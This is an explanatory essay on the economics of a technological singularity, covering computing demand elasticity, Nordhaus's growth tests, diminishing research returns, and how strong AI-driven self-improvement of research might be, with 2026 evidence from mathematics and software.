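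What happens when compute stops growing depends on how many methods are of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability equals A × T, up to a maximum of T². If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the developer has more compute. Real algorithms are less restricted, since the tests at fixed budgets also found gains. But much of the gain in those tests came from selecting better text, mostly from the same collection of web pages, and developers can't keep improving that selection indefinitely.

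A developer with a fixed budget would also find it harder to discover the most valuable methods. An improvement that helps mainly at large scale can look minor in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. AI systems that do research could propose and test many more ideas, but they would still need large training runs to recognise the best ones.

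## Whether cheaper computing speeds up technology as a whole

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of AI, but Kurzweil's conclusion is about technology and wealth in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes a forecast that by 2040 growing wealth would make America's debt look small. For cheap computing to have that effect, people have to keep finding worthwhile uses for it, and it has to speed up research in fields where calculation is only part of the work.

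### What people do with cheaper computing

*Singularity draft review* (Quiggin 2005), an economist's response to Kurzweil's book, describes two possible outcomes if computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. Computers might do mostly what they do already, only faster and at almost no cost. Computing would then shrink to a negligible part of the economy, and improving it further would add almost nothing to growth. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example is telecommunications, where productivity grew 4 or 5% a year for decades and then, from around 1990, about 70% a year for anything people could send digitally.

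The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the use of computing responds to its price. If the elasticity is a constant e, halving the price multiplies use by 2^e and spending by 2^e/2 = 2^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Spending after one halving of the price | Spending after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.87 | × 0.25 |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.2 | × 1.15 | × 4 |

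Computing comes to dominate the economy only if e stays above 1. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because the steady growth of about 3% a year that rich countries were used to would continue only if e were very close to 1.

He also suggests why it might be. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Suppose an amount of computing C is worth a × ln C to its users, so that every doubling adds the same value. They buy more until the value of the next unit, a/C, equals its price, p. Their spending, pC, then equals a at any price, so the elasticity is exactly 1.

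Language models have similarly diminishing returns. If people valued equal reductions in a model's prediction error equally, the published scaling exponents would imply an elasticity of about 0.9, and spending would fall as computing got cheaper. But a small reduction in error can make a useless model useful, and each new use raises *a*.

Worldwide spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while a dollar came to buy 2.5 times as much computing, so buyers acquired about 40 times as much. If lower prices had caused the whole increase, the price elasticity of demand would be about 4 (ln 40/ln 2.5), which is implausibly high. Most of the increase probably came from better models, and that source of demand will last only as long as people keep finding new uses for them.

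Opinions differ on whether cheaper computing will speed up technology as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his review in late November with a more doubtful introduction. He now finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they are, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost. His chart of flattening spending on AI tokens is weak evidence for such a large claim. But he is right that information technology's share of the economy has barely changed for decades.

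Kling points out that computers add to overall productivity growth in proportion to their share of the economy. Nvidia's sales run at about $460 billion a year, less than half a percent of the world economy. A product with a 0.5% share that improves 49% a year adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth. To add three percentage points, it would need a share of about 6%. This rule counts only the direct saving and leaves out any effect of cheaper computing on research.

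### Nordhaus's tests

In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus looked for signs of a takeover in economic data and modelled an economy in which computers and software can increasingly replace workers. In the simulation that *Failed Singularity Model* quotes, the number of workers is constant and technology makes this information capital 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25, which means that when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25% more of it per worker.

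Because that number is above 1, owners of capital receive a growing share of all income. In the standard version of such a model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^(1 − 1/1.25) = (effective capital per worker)^0.2

As capital's share of income rises, its 10% yearly improvement adds more to economic growth, so growth speeds up even if the pace of invention stays the same. The process is slow at first. If capital starts with a third of all income, raising its share to 90% means multiplying the ratio of capital income to labor income by 18, which takes 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, times as much effective capital. Technology improving at 10% a year would take about 150 years to supply that, or less if people also built more machines.

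Nordhaus derived six predictions for an economy approaching such a singularity. One is that productivity growth should be accelerating, but it was slowing, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post that summarises the tests. Another is that capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. The data contradicted four of the six predictions, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

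His data predate today's AI, but newer evidence has not yet overturned the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

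### Ideas get harder to find

Kurzweil's model of research assumes that the same computing power always increases knowledge by the same amount. Chip making is one test of this assumption. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured the research behind Moore's law by dividing companies' research spending by the pay of skilled workers. Transistor numbers kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a doubling roughly every ten years.

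One can put this into Kurzweil's model by making each addition to knowledge harder than the last:

dW/dt = c × N × W^(1−b)

W is still knowledge of how to build computers, N is now research effort, c is a constant, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, constant effort produces exponential growth, as Kurzweil assumed. If b is positive and N is constant, the solution is

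W = (W₀^b + bcNt)^(1/b)

This is polynomial growth, which eventually follows t^(1/b) and slows down in percentage terms every year. If research effort grows exponentially instead, as N₀ exp(gt), the solution becomes

W = [W₀^b + (bcN₀/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]^(1/b)

which settles into exponential growth at the rate g/b.

The chip figures give a rough value for b. Research effort grew at a continuous rate of about 0.067 a year (ln 18 over 43 years) and transistor numbers at 0.35, so b is 0.067/0.35, or about 0.2. The table compares what happened with what the model implies would have happened if companies had never increased their research effort.

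| Time from the start | Transistors with growing effort | Transistors with constant effort | Doubling time by then with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | × 1,000 | × 77 | 4.8 years |
| 40 years | × 1 million | × 760 | 7.5 years |

Progress can therefore stay exponential for a long time despite steeply diminishing returns, if someone keeps paying for exponentially more research. Chip companies could do this because their revenue was growing. But the number of human researchers can't outgrow the population indefinitely, and Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling in other industries too, including agriculture.

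### When AI does the research

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that AI will supply the missing researchers. Suppose that, on a fixed budget, research effort grows as W^f because cheaper computing pays for more AI researchers. The equation becomes

dW/dt = constant × W^(1−b+f)

If f is less than b, growth still slows down. If f equals b, growth is exponential. If f is greater than b, growth is faster than exponential and, in theory, W reaches infinity on a definite date. An AI that could do every part of the research would raise f to 1, far above the 0.2 needed for chips. But if people, factories or experiments still have to do some of the work, Amdahl's law applies, and f falls as those parts come to take up most of the time.

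AI already helps improve software and chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future AI chip and sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by 23%. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the feedback was weak.

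Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that such a loop could keep accelerating software progress without better chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but whether it would is the greatest uncertainty.

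The time needed for each round of improvement is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If no round can take less than three months, at most eight fit, however large each improvement is. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new chip manufacturing process takes years. AI may shorten the design work, but the factories still have to be built. Fast rounds would therefore have to come mainly from better software running on existing chips.

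*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the software loop is. It measures a model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. If each point raises research productivity by a fraction r, the strength of the loop is

(ln of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency / ln of yearly growth in research effort) × 6.5 × r

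If the result exceeds 1, progress sustains its own acceleration without growth in staff or chips. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first factor is 1 and r must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. It estimates from engineers' reports of their own productivity that r has been about 9% since coding agents appeared but is rising. An r of 9% makes the result about 0.6.

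Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Naam argues that AI research has sharply diminishing returns, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

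The inputs are so uncertain that they can support either side. The following table keeps r at 9% and changes only the two growth rates:

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Research effort per year | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 3 | 0.6 |
| × 10 | × 3 | 1.2 |
| × 3 | × 10 | 0.3 |

The second row uses Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress and would already imply a self-sustaining acceleration. The third is closer to Naam's view, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that computing counts as research effort, total effort has probably been growing much faster than threefold, and OpenAI has been getting less progress per unit of effort than the paper assumes.

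More recent evidence is less favourable to Naam, who in September saw no sign of a runaway acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously did in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. It called this highly uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed budget, because Anthropic's spending on computing was also rising enormously.

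Whether it could do so depends partly on hardware, since AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers' labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive. A note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with the *Economics* paper, lists the need for computing among several possible bottlenecks. It finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

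### Mathematics and software in 2026

Computing should help mathematics most, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November.

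Many of the new results were also cheap. In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, working on all of the roughly 4,000 problems cost between $0.4 million and $4 million.

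Cheaper chips can't explain such a sudden change, since at recent rates a dollar buys only about 22% more computing after six months. The models had become good enough to solve problems that no affordable amount of computing would have solved before. They depended on years of growth in training compute, but most of that growth came from higher spending, and better methods also helped improve the models.

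It is also unclear how soon these results will affect other technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, but the improvement is too small to be worth using soon. Aaronson still expects practical uses to follow once people or AI models have understood the new ideas, as they have for earlier mathematics.

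In software, more of the work lies outside the part that AI speeds up. The *Economics* paper cites a report that the code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But code is an intermediate product, and the paper lists smaller productivity gains from workers' own reports: about fourfold in Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos Preview model, and 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers.

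Amdahl's law shows how a large gain in coding can become a small one in finished software. Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind a software release and AI makes it eight times as fast. Releases then come out only about 1.5 times as often:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) = 1.5

Even instant coding would make releases only about 1.7 times as frequent, unless AI also sped up tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. AI agents can already do some of these tasks, so the limit may rise.
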